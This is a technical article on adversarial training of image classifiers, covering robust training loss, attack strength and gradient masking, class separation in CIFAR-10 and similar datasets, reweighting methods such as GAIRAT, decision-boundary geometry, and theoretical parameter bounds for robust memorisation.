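# Zero training loss and the capacity limits of models under adversarial training

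## Adversarial training and what zero training loss would mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually, the input is an image that the model classified correctly before its pixels were changed by amounts a person would hardly notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. A simple one-step attack on the digits cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

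Adversarial training is the main defence against adversarial attacks. It fits a model to the worst version of each training example that an attacker could produce within a fixed limit, rather than to the original example. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still describes it as the most effective practical way to get a robust network.

Ordinary networks routinely fit their training data exactly, but adversarially trained networks often stop well short, and those that get close usually lose robustness on new data. A common explanation is that the networks lack capacity, meaning that the range of functions they can represent is too narrow for the harder task. Testing that explanation requires a careful definition of "zero training loss" when the inputs are adversarially perturbed, because the phrase can mean several different things and some training methods make zero loss impossible from the start.

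### The objective and one step of training

Adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here f is the network, which turns an image into a probability for each class, and xᵢ is one of n training images, with label yᵢ. The attacker adds the change δ to the image. The loss L grows as the network puts less probability on the right label. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ in some norm. Under ℓ∞, the most common choice, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under ℓ2, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A training image's perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within ε of it. The outer minimisation minimises the robust training loss, which is the average over the training images of the highest loss in each ball.

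Finding the exact maximum inside the brackets is computationally infeasible for realistic networks, so training uses an approximate attack. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Take an image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. PGD starts from a random point in the ball. A pixel with the value 120 may range from 112 to 128, and suppose the random start puts it at 125. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and keeps only the sign. If raising this pixel raises the loss, the pixel goes up by a fixed step of 2, to 127. PGD then recomputes the gradient at the new image. If the sign is the same, another step would take the pixel to 129, outside the ball, so the projection puts it back at 128. In symbols, each step is

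x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′), y)) )

where α is the step size, the gradient is with respect to the image x′, and Π is the projection onto the ball. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps per image on CIFAR-10. Only after the last one do the parameters change: an ordinary gradient step on θ lowers the loss at the attacked image. When the same image comes round again the network is different, and the attack starts afresh.

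The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates the worst-case perturbation with little computation. It takes a single step of the full size ε, as if the loss were linear across the ε-ball.

Lowering the loss at one attacked point may not lower the maximum over the ball. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Neither condition holds here, since the networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the robust training loss fell steadily.

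### A loss measured against one attack

A training run records the loss at the point the attack found. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, this is a lower bound on the worst-case loss over the ball, because the attack may not find the maximum. If the recorded loss reached zero, the attack used in training would have failed on every image, but another attack might still succeed.

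With a weak attack, this gap can be very large. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes a related failure of single-step methods, catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD drops sharply during training.

PGD approximates the true maximum much better. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The number of steps still matters, as their CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8%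 under twenty. Evaluators restart PGD from several random points because a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

A very low adversarial training loss can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, pointed out that the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the image shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the right label approaches 1. In finite-precision arithmetic it becomes exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's logits (its raw scores, before their conversion into probabilities) by a large constant can therefore make PGD fail without changing any of the network's decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the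 gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Apparent robustness that exists only because gradient attacks miss adversarial perturbations is called gradient masking. Minimising the loss pushes confidence up, so gradient masking is most worrying when the robust training loss is near zero.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but two models, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 of them. For sound adversarially trained networks, the difference between PGD and AutoAttack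 results is usually small. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is about 1% above the AutoAttack figure.

Certified training, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reviews, minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss in the ball. If this bound reached zero on the training set, the worst-case loss there would also be zero. But a loose bound can stay high even when the network is robust, so failing to reach zero is less informative.

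### Zero error and zero loss

Robust training error is the share of training images that the network misclassifies under attack. It can be zero while the robust training loss is well above zero. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction for ordinary training, where the loss keeps falling long after the training error reaches zero.

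The reason is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right label. A ten-class network that puts 0.4 on the right label and less on each of the others classifies the image correctly, but its loss is 0.92. The loss falls to 0.01 at p = 0.99 and reaches zero only at p = 1. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) observes that no finite logits can produce p = 1. Adversarial training measures the loss at the worst point in the ball around each training image, so the loss approaches zero only if p approaches 1 at that point for every image. No network can therefore have exactly zero robust cross-entropy, so the question is how close one can get.

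A low loss guarantees a low error, but the converse is not true. If the network misclassifies an image, then p is at most one half, and the loss on that image is at least ln 2, about 0.69. The error therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69, so a robust training loss of 0.07 means an error of at most about 10% on the training images against the same attack.

The distinction between loss and error matters for the capacity claim because adversarial training can reach near-zero robust training error. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 to almost 100% robust training accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack.

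Average loss can also be a poor guide to accuracy when comparing models. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports on two networks adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their mean losses rose almost identically over twenty PGD steps, but their robust accuracies at 0.2 differed substantially. Some of that mismatch probably arises because the loss curves used an attack of size 0.1 rather than 0.2.

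### Recipes that change the zero point

Not all adversarial training minimises the objective above. The best-known variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from an identity: robust error equals the error on unperturbed inputs plus the share of inputs that the network gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES gives each part its own differentiable penalty. In the form most people now use, it solves

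min over θ of Σᵢ { CE(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · max over x′ in the ball of xᵢ of KL( f(xᵢ) ‖ f(x′) ) }

where CE is cross-entropy on the clean image and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The attack looks for the point where the prediction changes most, and the label plays no part in that search. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a CIFAR-10 network, robust test accuracy went from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

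A TRADES loss near zero would require the model to be nearly certain on the clean images and to barely change its predictions anywhere in the ball. Plain PGD training has the same ideal end point. Away from zero, the two losses measure different things, so their values shouldn't be compared.

Label smoothing removes the zero altogether. It replaces the target "probability 1 on the true class" with a softer one, taking a fraction s of the probability and spreading it evenly over all K classes. With s = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Cross-entropy against such a target is lowest when the network outputs exactly those probabilities, and the lowest value is the entropy of the target:

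−0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.50 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. A network at this floor makes no mistakes. Its logit for the true class exceeds each of the others by ln 91, about 4.5, and any further confidence would raise the loss. The floor depends on the number of classes. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, the same s gives about 1.01 nats.

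Label smoothing is common in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues followed a leading CIFAR-10 recipe that combines TRADES at β = 5 with smoothing of 0.1. Labels enter only the first term of the TRADES loss, so the combined training loss cannot fall below 0.50, however large the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) also settled on 0.1. Smoothing does little harm and may help slightly. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 48.5% without smoothing, 48.8% with 0.1 and 49.2% with 0.2.

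Ishida and colleagues proposed a method for ordinary training, called flooding, that deliberately keeps the training loss above zero. It replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b for a chosen level b, so that training lowers the loss when it is above b and raises it when it is below. The network can still classify every training example correctly. A training loss that levels off above zero is therefore weak evidence of a capacity limit until one has checked whether the training method keeps it there.

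### Exact fitting without an attacker

The comparison with ordinary training rests largely on one experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, which networks could fit only by memorizing them, and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy but only 9.8% test accuracy, roughly the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same architecture also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was between 86% and 89%. On ImageNet, with over a million random labels, training accuracy reached 95.2% without any tuning for random labels.

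*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks trained on random labels reached a training error close to zero, whereas classical theory predicts a high one. That theory holds that networks do well on new data because the functions they can effectively learn are simple. The near-zero error means that, in ordinary training on data of this size, neither capacity nor optimisation prevents an exact fit.

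Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than the networks in their experiments had. The theorem covers n separate points, so the count of 2n + d does not carry over to adversarial training, which requires the right label throughout n balls, each containing infinitely many points.

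### Three meanings of "training on"

The literature contains three quite different experiments on continuing to train after the loss has levelled off, and whether this helps depends on the kind of training.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that with more adversarial training on the same images, the robust training loss keeps falling while robust test error rises. They named this robust overfitting in their paper *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

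*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reported that networks can also become robust through ordinary training, with no attacks on the training images, if it continues long after they fit those images exactly. The paper called this "delayed robustness" and used PGD only to measure it.

The remaining possibility is adversarial training on fresh data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on synthetic images from generative models, using as many as 300 million for their best network. In the runs behind their scaling laws, they used each image about once, so the network had little chance to memorise. The loss on each new batch, measured before the network updates on it, estimates how the network performs on unseen images from the same generator. A low value would therefore be evidence of robustness on new data, whereas a low loss on 50,000 repeated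 images would not.

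## Measurements of the decision boundary: can every perturbation ball be fitted?

A classifier can fit every perturbation ball only if balls of different classes do not overlap. Suppose one altered image lies within ε of two training images with different labels. The network gives that image a single set of probabilities. If it puts p on one label, it can put at most 1 − p on the other, so the two worst-case losses add up to at least −ln p − ln(1 − p). This sum is smallest at p = ½, so the average loss on the two images is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however large the network is.

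The robustness ratio is ρ = ε / (D/2), where ε is the radius of the perturbation balls and D is the smallest distance between two differently labelled images. If ρ is below 1, no balls of different classes overlap, and if it is above 1, at least one pair does.

### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured D on four image datasets with an exact nearest-neighbour search. The distances below are in ℓ∞, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the last column follows from the other two.

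| Training set | Usual ε | Smallest distance D | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.30 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.67 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 |

For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.031 and D/2 is 0.106. No two balls of different classes would touch until the attacker's budget rose from 8 to about 27 on the 0–255 scale. The highest ρ among common settings is probably 0.81, for MNIST with the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

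A few training images are exceptions. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. One picture appears twice in that dataset, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other, so no classifier can fit both. Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs. These pairs have little effect on the average training loss, since one contradictory pair in SVHN raises its lowest possible value by only about 0.00002.

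D also shrinks as a dataset grows, because more images make a close pair more likely. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance of 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.212 for the full training set. The smallest ℓ2 distance for those 10,000 images is 3.61, so the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 gives a ρ of about 0.28.

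Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. For a fixed training set, their construction amounts to choosing the class of the nearest training image. If D is the smallest distance between training images of different classes, an attacked image is at most ε from its original and, by the triangle inequality, at least D − ε from every training image of another class. When ε is less than D/2, the nearest training image therefore always has the correct class.

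The same construction can bring the robust training loss on CIFAR-10 as close to zero as one likes. Let the logit for each class be −s times the distance to the nearest training image of that class, where s is a positive constant. Throughout every perturbation ball, the correct logit then exceeds each of the others by at least s × (0.212 − 0.063), or 0.149s. With s = 100, the worst-case loss is below 0.00001, and a larger s lowers it further. However, this classifier has to store all 50,000 training images and is not guaranteed to do well on new ones.

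It is less clear whether a network of ordinary size can do the same. Yang and colleagues trained a 40-layer network, ten times the usual width, with access to the test images. It reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. In their main experiments, which used only the training set, the same architecture and loss function gave a robust training accuracy of about 85%. The optimiser was different, and the set of images may have been too, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the 99.99% result is a reason not to treat 85% as the limit of what the architecture can represent.

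A low ρ does not make a dataset easy. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes but different robust accuracies. ρ depends only on the closest pair, not on how the rest of the images are arranged.

When Yang and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, D fell from 0.212 to 0.125. This gives ρ = 0.50, so even randomly labelled balls don't overlap. The mean distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. Under random labels, about nine in ten of an image's neighbours have a different label, so 0.476 is close to the mean distance to the nearest image of any class. The true labels barely increase that distance, which means CIFAR-10 classes are thoroughly mixed when measured by pixels. *Adversarial Feature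 Alignment* (2024) uses "misalignment" for cases where an image is closer to an image from another class than to any from its own.

### How the loss rises as the gap closes

A one-dimensional example isolates the effect of ρ on the loss. One training point is at +1 with label y = +1, and the other is at −1 with label y = −1. The classifier is f(x) = wx, and the loss is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))). The points are 2 apart, so ρ equals ε.

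The attacker's best move is to push the point at +1 down to 1 − ε, where the score is w(1 − ε). The other point is symmetrical. The worst-case loss is therefore

ln(1 + e^(−w(1 − ε)))

With w = 10, the adversarial loss is 0.007 at ε = 0.5, 0.31 at ε = 0.9 and 0.69 at ε = 1. Making the classifier steeper by raising w to 50 brings the loss at ε = 0.9 back to 0.007. At ε = 0.99, reaching the same loss takes w = 500. At ε = 1, the attacker can move both points to 0, where the score is zero for every w, so the loss stays at ln 2. When ε is greater than 1, the attacker can push each point across to the other side, so a steeper slope increases the loss and the best choice is w = 0.

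Holding the loss at a given level requires a slope proportional to 1/(1 − ρ). For CIFAR-10, with ρ = 0.30, that is only 1.4 times the slope needed without an attacker. If only the gap between classes mattered, adversarial training at 8/255 would be barely harder than ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues estimated how fast a network's output can change within the balls around CIFAR-10 test images. The estimate was 426 for ordinary training, 26 for adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with β = 6. Since ordinary training produces much steeper networks, a limit on steepness is unlikely to explain why adversarially trained networks have higher training loss.

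### Why the boundary may have to bend

On a line, the boundary between two classes is a point. In higher dimensions it has a shape, and Mądry and colleagues argued that the difficulty comes from this shape. They drew a set of points that a straight line separates easily, then drew a square, the two-dimensional ℓ∞ ball, around each point. The line cut through several squares, and only a boundary that wound between them classified every square correctly.

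Three points are enough to reproduce the effect: two of class A at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and one of class B at (0, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. The ℓ∞ distance between the classes is 2, so a budget of 0.6 gives ρ = 0.6 and the squares do not overlap. But the squares around the A points reach up to height 0.6, and the square around B reaches down to 0.4. Any straight line with both A squares on one side also has everything directly between them on that side, including the bottom of B's square, so no straight line can separate the squares. The boundary has to pass above the A squares at the sides and dip below B's square in the middle. At any budget below 0.5, a straight line is enough.

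A classifier limited to straight boundaries can fit every perturbation ball only if there is a gap between whole classes. If the boundary can bend, a gap between each pair of images from different classes is enough. In CIFAR-10, the pairwise gap is larger than it needs to be, but the classes are so mixed in pixel space that the boundary might have to bend a great deal, and a network needs parameters to bend its boundary.

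The drawing is an illustration, though, and Mądry and colleagues did not measure any boundaries to support it.

### Volume is the wrong measure

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2020) gives a different reason why adversarial training should exhaust a network's capacity. The training has to smooth the network's output over a whole neighbourhood of each image. The paper puts the neighbourhood's volume at (1 + ε)^d, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is enormous even for a small ε, reaching about 10^41 for CIFAR-10 with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255.

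The argument fails because volume is a poor measure of how hard a region is to classify. Volume also depends on the scale used for pixel values, which doesn't affect the task. The exact volume of an ℓ∞ ball is (2ε)^d, which for CIFAR-10 is about 10^3699 if pixels run from 0 to 255 and about 10^−3694 if they run from 0 to 1.

A straight boundary can also cover a large ball as cheaply as a small one. Let the boundary be the set where w·x + b = 0. An image x with label y = ±1 has its whole ℓ∞ ball on the right side when

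y(w·x + b) > ε · Σ|wᵢ|

The classifier has 3,073 parameters and must satisfy one condition per image, whatever the value of ε. In the one-dimensional example, likewise, adding 3,071 coordinates, all equal to zero, to the two points greatly changes the volume of the balls, but a classifier that puts zero weight on the new coordinates has the same worst-case loss as before, 0.007 at ε = 0.5.

Dimension can still matter through the sum on the right-hand side. If the boundary relies on small contributions from thousands of pixels, an attacker can shift all of those pixels slightly, and the shifts add up. This reduces the margin, the distance from an image to the boundary. The volume of the perturbation balls requires no extra capacity when margins are wide, but narrow margins force the boundary to bend, which uses capacity.

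Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also observed that large networks rarely reached zero robust training error in 100 passes through the data. This evidence for their claim doesn't depend on the volume argument.

### Giving more weight to images near the boundary

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reasoned that if a model's capacity is limited, training should give more weight to images close to the decision boundary, because these are the easiest to attack. They called this method GAIRAT.

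The true margin is infeasible to compute for a deep network, so GAIRAT uses a proxy. It runs K steps of PGD from the clean image and counts the steps, κ, before the network misclassifies the result. An image that the network gets wrong without any attack has κ = 0, and one that survives the whole attack has κ = K. The weight on its loss is

ω = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2

where λ controls how strongly the method favours vulnerable images. A very large λ gives every image the same weight, which is standard adversarial training. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight is almost exactly 1 at κ = 0, then 0.98 at κ = 3, 0.50 at κ = 5, 0.02 at κ = 7 and 0.00005 at κ = 10. GAIRAT rescales the weights within each batch so that they sum to 1. It also starts with a period of equal weights, since the boundary means little early in training.

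GAIRAT gives an image that is still classified correctly after all ten attack steps about one twenty-thousandth the weight of an image the network already gets wrong. It therefore does little to lower the loss on images that look safe, and its robust training error was higher than that of standard adversarial training.

GAIRAT's test results initially looked good. On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained with GAIRAT had 53.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at the end of training, compared with 46.7% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was only about one point lower.

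But κ is a poor measure of distance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues approximated the distance to the boundary by κ times the step size. In their smaller CIFAR-10 experiments the step was 2/255, so ten steps would mean a distance of 20/255, but the attack never goes further than 8/255 from the image. Four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the ball, so a κ above 4 mostly reflects how long the search took.

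Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, found an image on which ordinary PGD stalled after about 14 steps and never succeeded, so the image received the maximum κ of 50. A version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size fooled the network at step 15, so the same image could count as very safe or fairly vulnerable depending on the attack. They proposed replacing κ with the probability of the right class minus the largest probability of any other class, which varies continuously and needs no step count. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) argues that this difference may not match the true distance to the boundary either, even for images very close to it.

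### What stronger attacks did to the gain

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a slightly modified version of PGD. They multiplied the network's logits by 10 while computing the attack, which changes the gradients but not the predictions. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 43.9%, and to 43.3% with more steps and five random restarts. Standard adversarial training had its lowest accuracy, about 46%, with unscaled logits, and multiplying them by 10 weakened the attack. GAIRAT had seemed more robust than standard adversarial training before the rescaling, but was slightly less robust when each was tested against its stronger attack.

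Hitaj and colleagues diagnosed gradient masking in GAIRAT. A plausible mechanism is that GAIRAT produces small logits, which make its class probabilities fairly even. The cross-entropy gradient then moves the image towards all the wrong classes at once, whereas with larger logits it would move the image mainly towards the highest-scoring wrong class.

The results of Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained the same wide architecture in three ways and tested each version with several attacks. Their own method, MAIL, weights images by the difference in probabilities. The Carlini–Wagner attack directly targets the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

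| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images (%) | Standard adversarial training | GAIRAT | MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.8 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 49.4 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.4 | 45.6 | 51.3 |
| AutoAttack | 48.5 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

GAIRAT's accuracy was nine points higher than that of standard adversarial training under PGD but eight points lower under AutoAttack. On a smaller network, the AutoAttack gap was more than eleven points. MAIL avoided most of this loss but was still slightly less accurate than standard adversarial training. Combined with TRADES, MAIL added 0.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy on the wide network and 2.5 on the smaller one.

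Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT is weaker against attacks other than PGD. They built a variant that also trains on Carlini–Wagner examples and 500,000 extra images. It scored 59.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for an earlier method with the same extra data.

A large gain from reweighting would have been decent evidence that capacity was scarce and badly allocated, but most of the apparent gain was an artefact of the attack. This doesn't prove that networks have capacity to spare, since a weighting scheme can fail for many reasons.

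### Measured distance and curvature

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the boundary more directly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the study searched for the closest boundary point, then the next closest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. It compared ordinary networks with ones adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy along the closest direction fell with distance as follows.

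| ℓ2 distance from the image | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 86.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 79.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 65.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

Ordinary training leaves the boundary within 0.5 of every image, and usually much closer. The boundary is also close in many directions. At a distance of 0.25, accuracy was only 10.5% even along the tenth direction. Adversarial training moves the boundary out, but not as far as the data would allow. Half the smallest ℓ2 distance between classes is about 1.8 on the 10,000-image sample, but the adversarially trained network already misclassifies most images at a distance of 1.

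These distances are upper bounds, because a better search might find a closer boundary point. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) warns that when networks are trained far past their best test loss, their gradients often vanish away from the boundary, which makes one-step attacks such as FGSM much less useful for locating it.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature, using 50 of the images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, near the images and further away. The curvature depended much more on how a network was trained than on its architecture or test accuracy.

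This seems to contradict the drawing by Mądry and colleagues, in which the ordinary boundary is straight and the robust one winds. The drawing is certainly wrong about ordinary networks, whose boundaries are close to the data and strongly curved, but fitting every ball may still take extra bending. A boundary that just touches an ℓ2 ball of radius r cannot curve around it more tightly than the ball's own surface, so larger balls allow only wider bends around an image. A robust boundary could therefore be flatter at each point and still have a complicated overall shape. Paiton and colleagues also used test images and trained networks, and the boundary of a network that has not fitted some difficult training images doesn't have to bend around them.

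There is less evidence about what happens during training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tracked κ through a run of standard adversarial training and saw it rise as more training images became hard to attack, with a jump when they cut the learning rate at epoch 30. The loss gradient near the boundary, measured on test images, also grew abruptly at each cut in the learning rate. They took this as a sign that the boundary was becoming more contorted around the attacked images. However, the size of the gradient is a loose proxy for curvature, because it also grows when a network becomes more confident and all its logits increase, which can happen without the boundary moving.

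## Proofs about how many parameters robust fitting needs

The nearest-image classifier fits every perturbation ball in CIFAR-10, but only by storing all 50,000 training images. Theorists have tried to work out how small a neural network can be and still fit every ball.

The proofs concern a dataset of N labelled points in d dimensions. A network robustly memorises the dataset at robustness ratio ρ if it outputs the right label throughout the perturbation ball around each point. At ρ = 0 each ball is a single point, so the task is ordinary memorisation. The number of parameters needed depends on the radius only through ρ. If every coordinate and the radius are doubled, halving the first-layer weights gives a network that robustly memorises the scaled dataset with the same number of parameters.

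Robust memorisation requires only correct predicted labels, but a network large enough to achieve it can also reach a robust training loss near zero. As with the nearest-image classifier, scaling up the output makes the worst-case loss arbitrarily small.

Most of the results below leave out constant factors, and often logarithms too, so the numbers they give for real datasets are rough.

### Ordinary memorisation

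Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that, without an attacker, a ReLU network with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can memorise N points that are not too close together. In a ReLU network, the standard kind, each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For CIFAR-10, √N is about 224, compared with about 103,000 parameters in the two-layer theorem of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues.

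An arbitrary assignment of ten labels to 50,000 images contains about 166,000 bits of information, so a network with 224 weights would need about 740 bits of precision per weight to memorise it. Vardi and colleagues proved that any network with far fewer parameters than data points needs such high-precision weights. With ordinary 32-bit precision, memorising these labels takes at least about 5,200 weights.

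### The VC-dimension argument

The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If networks of some size can memorise any N points with any labels, their VC dimension is at least N. A ReLU network with P parameters has a VC dimension of at most order P², so P must be at least of order √N. This bound leaves little room to improve on the construction of Vardi and colleagues.

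Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, applied the same reasoning to perturbation balls and proved that a family able to robustly fit any N points has a VC dimension of at least order Nd. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, concluded from this that the network needs at least order √(Nd) parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is about 12,400, compared with 224 for ordinary fitting.

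It may seem odd that d enters at all, since there are still only N labels to fit. A proof by Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, makes the reason visible. Take k test points, each one unit along a different coordinate axis, and choose any pattern of plus and minus labels for them. Now build two training points to match the pattern:

- The positive training point has coordinate +1 on every axis whose test point is a plus, and −1 on every axis whose test point is a minus.
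- The negative training point is its mirror image, with all the signs reversed.

The two training points are 2√k apart, so the perturbation balls have radius ρ√k. A test point marked plus agrees with the positive training point on its own axis and differs from it by 1 on each of the other k − 1 axes, so the distance between them is √(k − 1). If ρ is at least √(1 − 1/k), the test point lies inside the positive ball or on its surface, and a robust network must label it plus. The same holds for test points marked minus and the negative ball. A family that can robustly fit any two points can therefore label k test points in every possible way. Repeating the construction with N/2 pairs, placed far apart, gives kN/2 test points.

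The largest usable k is about 1/(1 − ρ²), up to a maximum of d, so the number of parameters must be at least of order √(N/(1 − ρ²)). Neither Gao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues specified how large ρ must be for their bound. Kim and colleagues prove the √(Nd) bound for ρ of at least √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10. At the measured ρ of about 0.3, k is 1, and the argument gives no stronger bound than the one for ordinary memorisation.

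Limited precision makes the requirement near ρ = 1 much stricter. A network with P weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32P) possible settings, so its VC dimension is at most 32P. To label the 76.8 million test points that the construction gives for CIFAR-10, such a network would need at least 2.4 million weights.

### Why the first layer has to be wide

Kim and colleagues also found a width requirement that appears at much lower ρ. When the attacker's budget is measured in ℓ2, the first hidden layer of a fully connected network must have at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units for some datasets.

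The dataset behind this bound has one class at the origin and the other at d points, each one unit along a coordinate axis. The classes are 1 apart, so the balls have radius ρ/2. Let the first layer have m units and weight matrix W. The network's output depends on an input x only through Wx, so two inputs that differ by a vector v with Wv = 0 get the same output. These vectors form the null space of W, which has at least d − m dimensions.

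Any point in the ball around the origin needs a different label from any point in the ball around an axis point, so the difference between the two points cannot lie in the null space. These differences fill a ball of radius ρ around the axis point. The null space is therefore at least ρ away from every axis point.

A large subspace cannot stay at least ρ away from every axis point. The squared lengths of the d axis points' projections onto a subspace add up to the subspace's dimension, which here is at least d − m. At least one axis point therefore has a projection with squared length at least (d − m)/d, and by Pythagoras its squared distance from the subspace is at most m/d. So ρ² ≤ m/d, which means m ≥ ρ²d.

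Without an attacker, a single unit can fit the same dataset by adding up all the coordinates, which gives 0 at the origin and 1 at every axis point. An attacker can shift that sum by ρ√d/2, so one unit still works as long as ρ is below 1/√d, or 0.018 for images of CIFAR-10's size. Above that threshold, small changes to thousands of coordinates add up to more than the gap between the classes, and the network needs more units.

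With N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the bounds are as follows. The last two rows leave out constants and logarithms.

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Units needed in the first layer | 277 | 2,489 |
| Weights needed in the first layer | 0.85 million | 7.6 million |
| Parameters needed by the VC argument | 234 | 513 |
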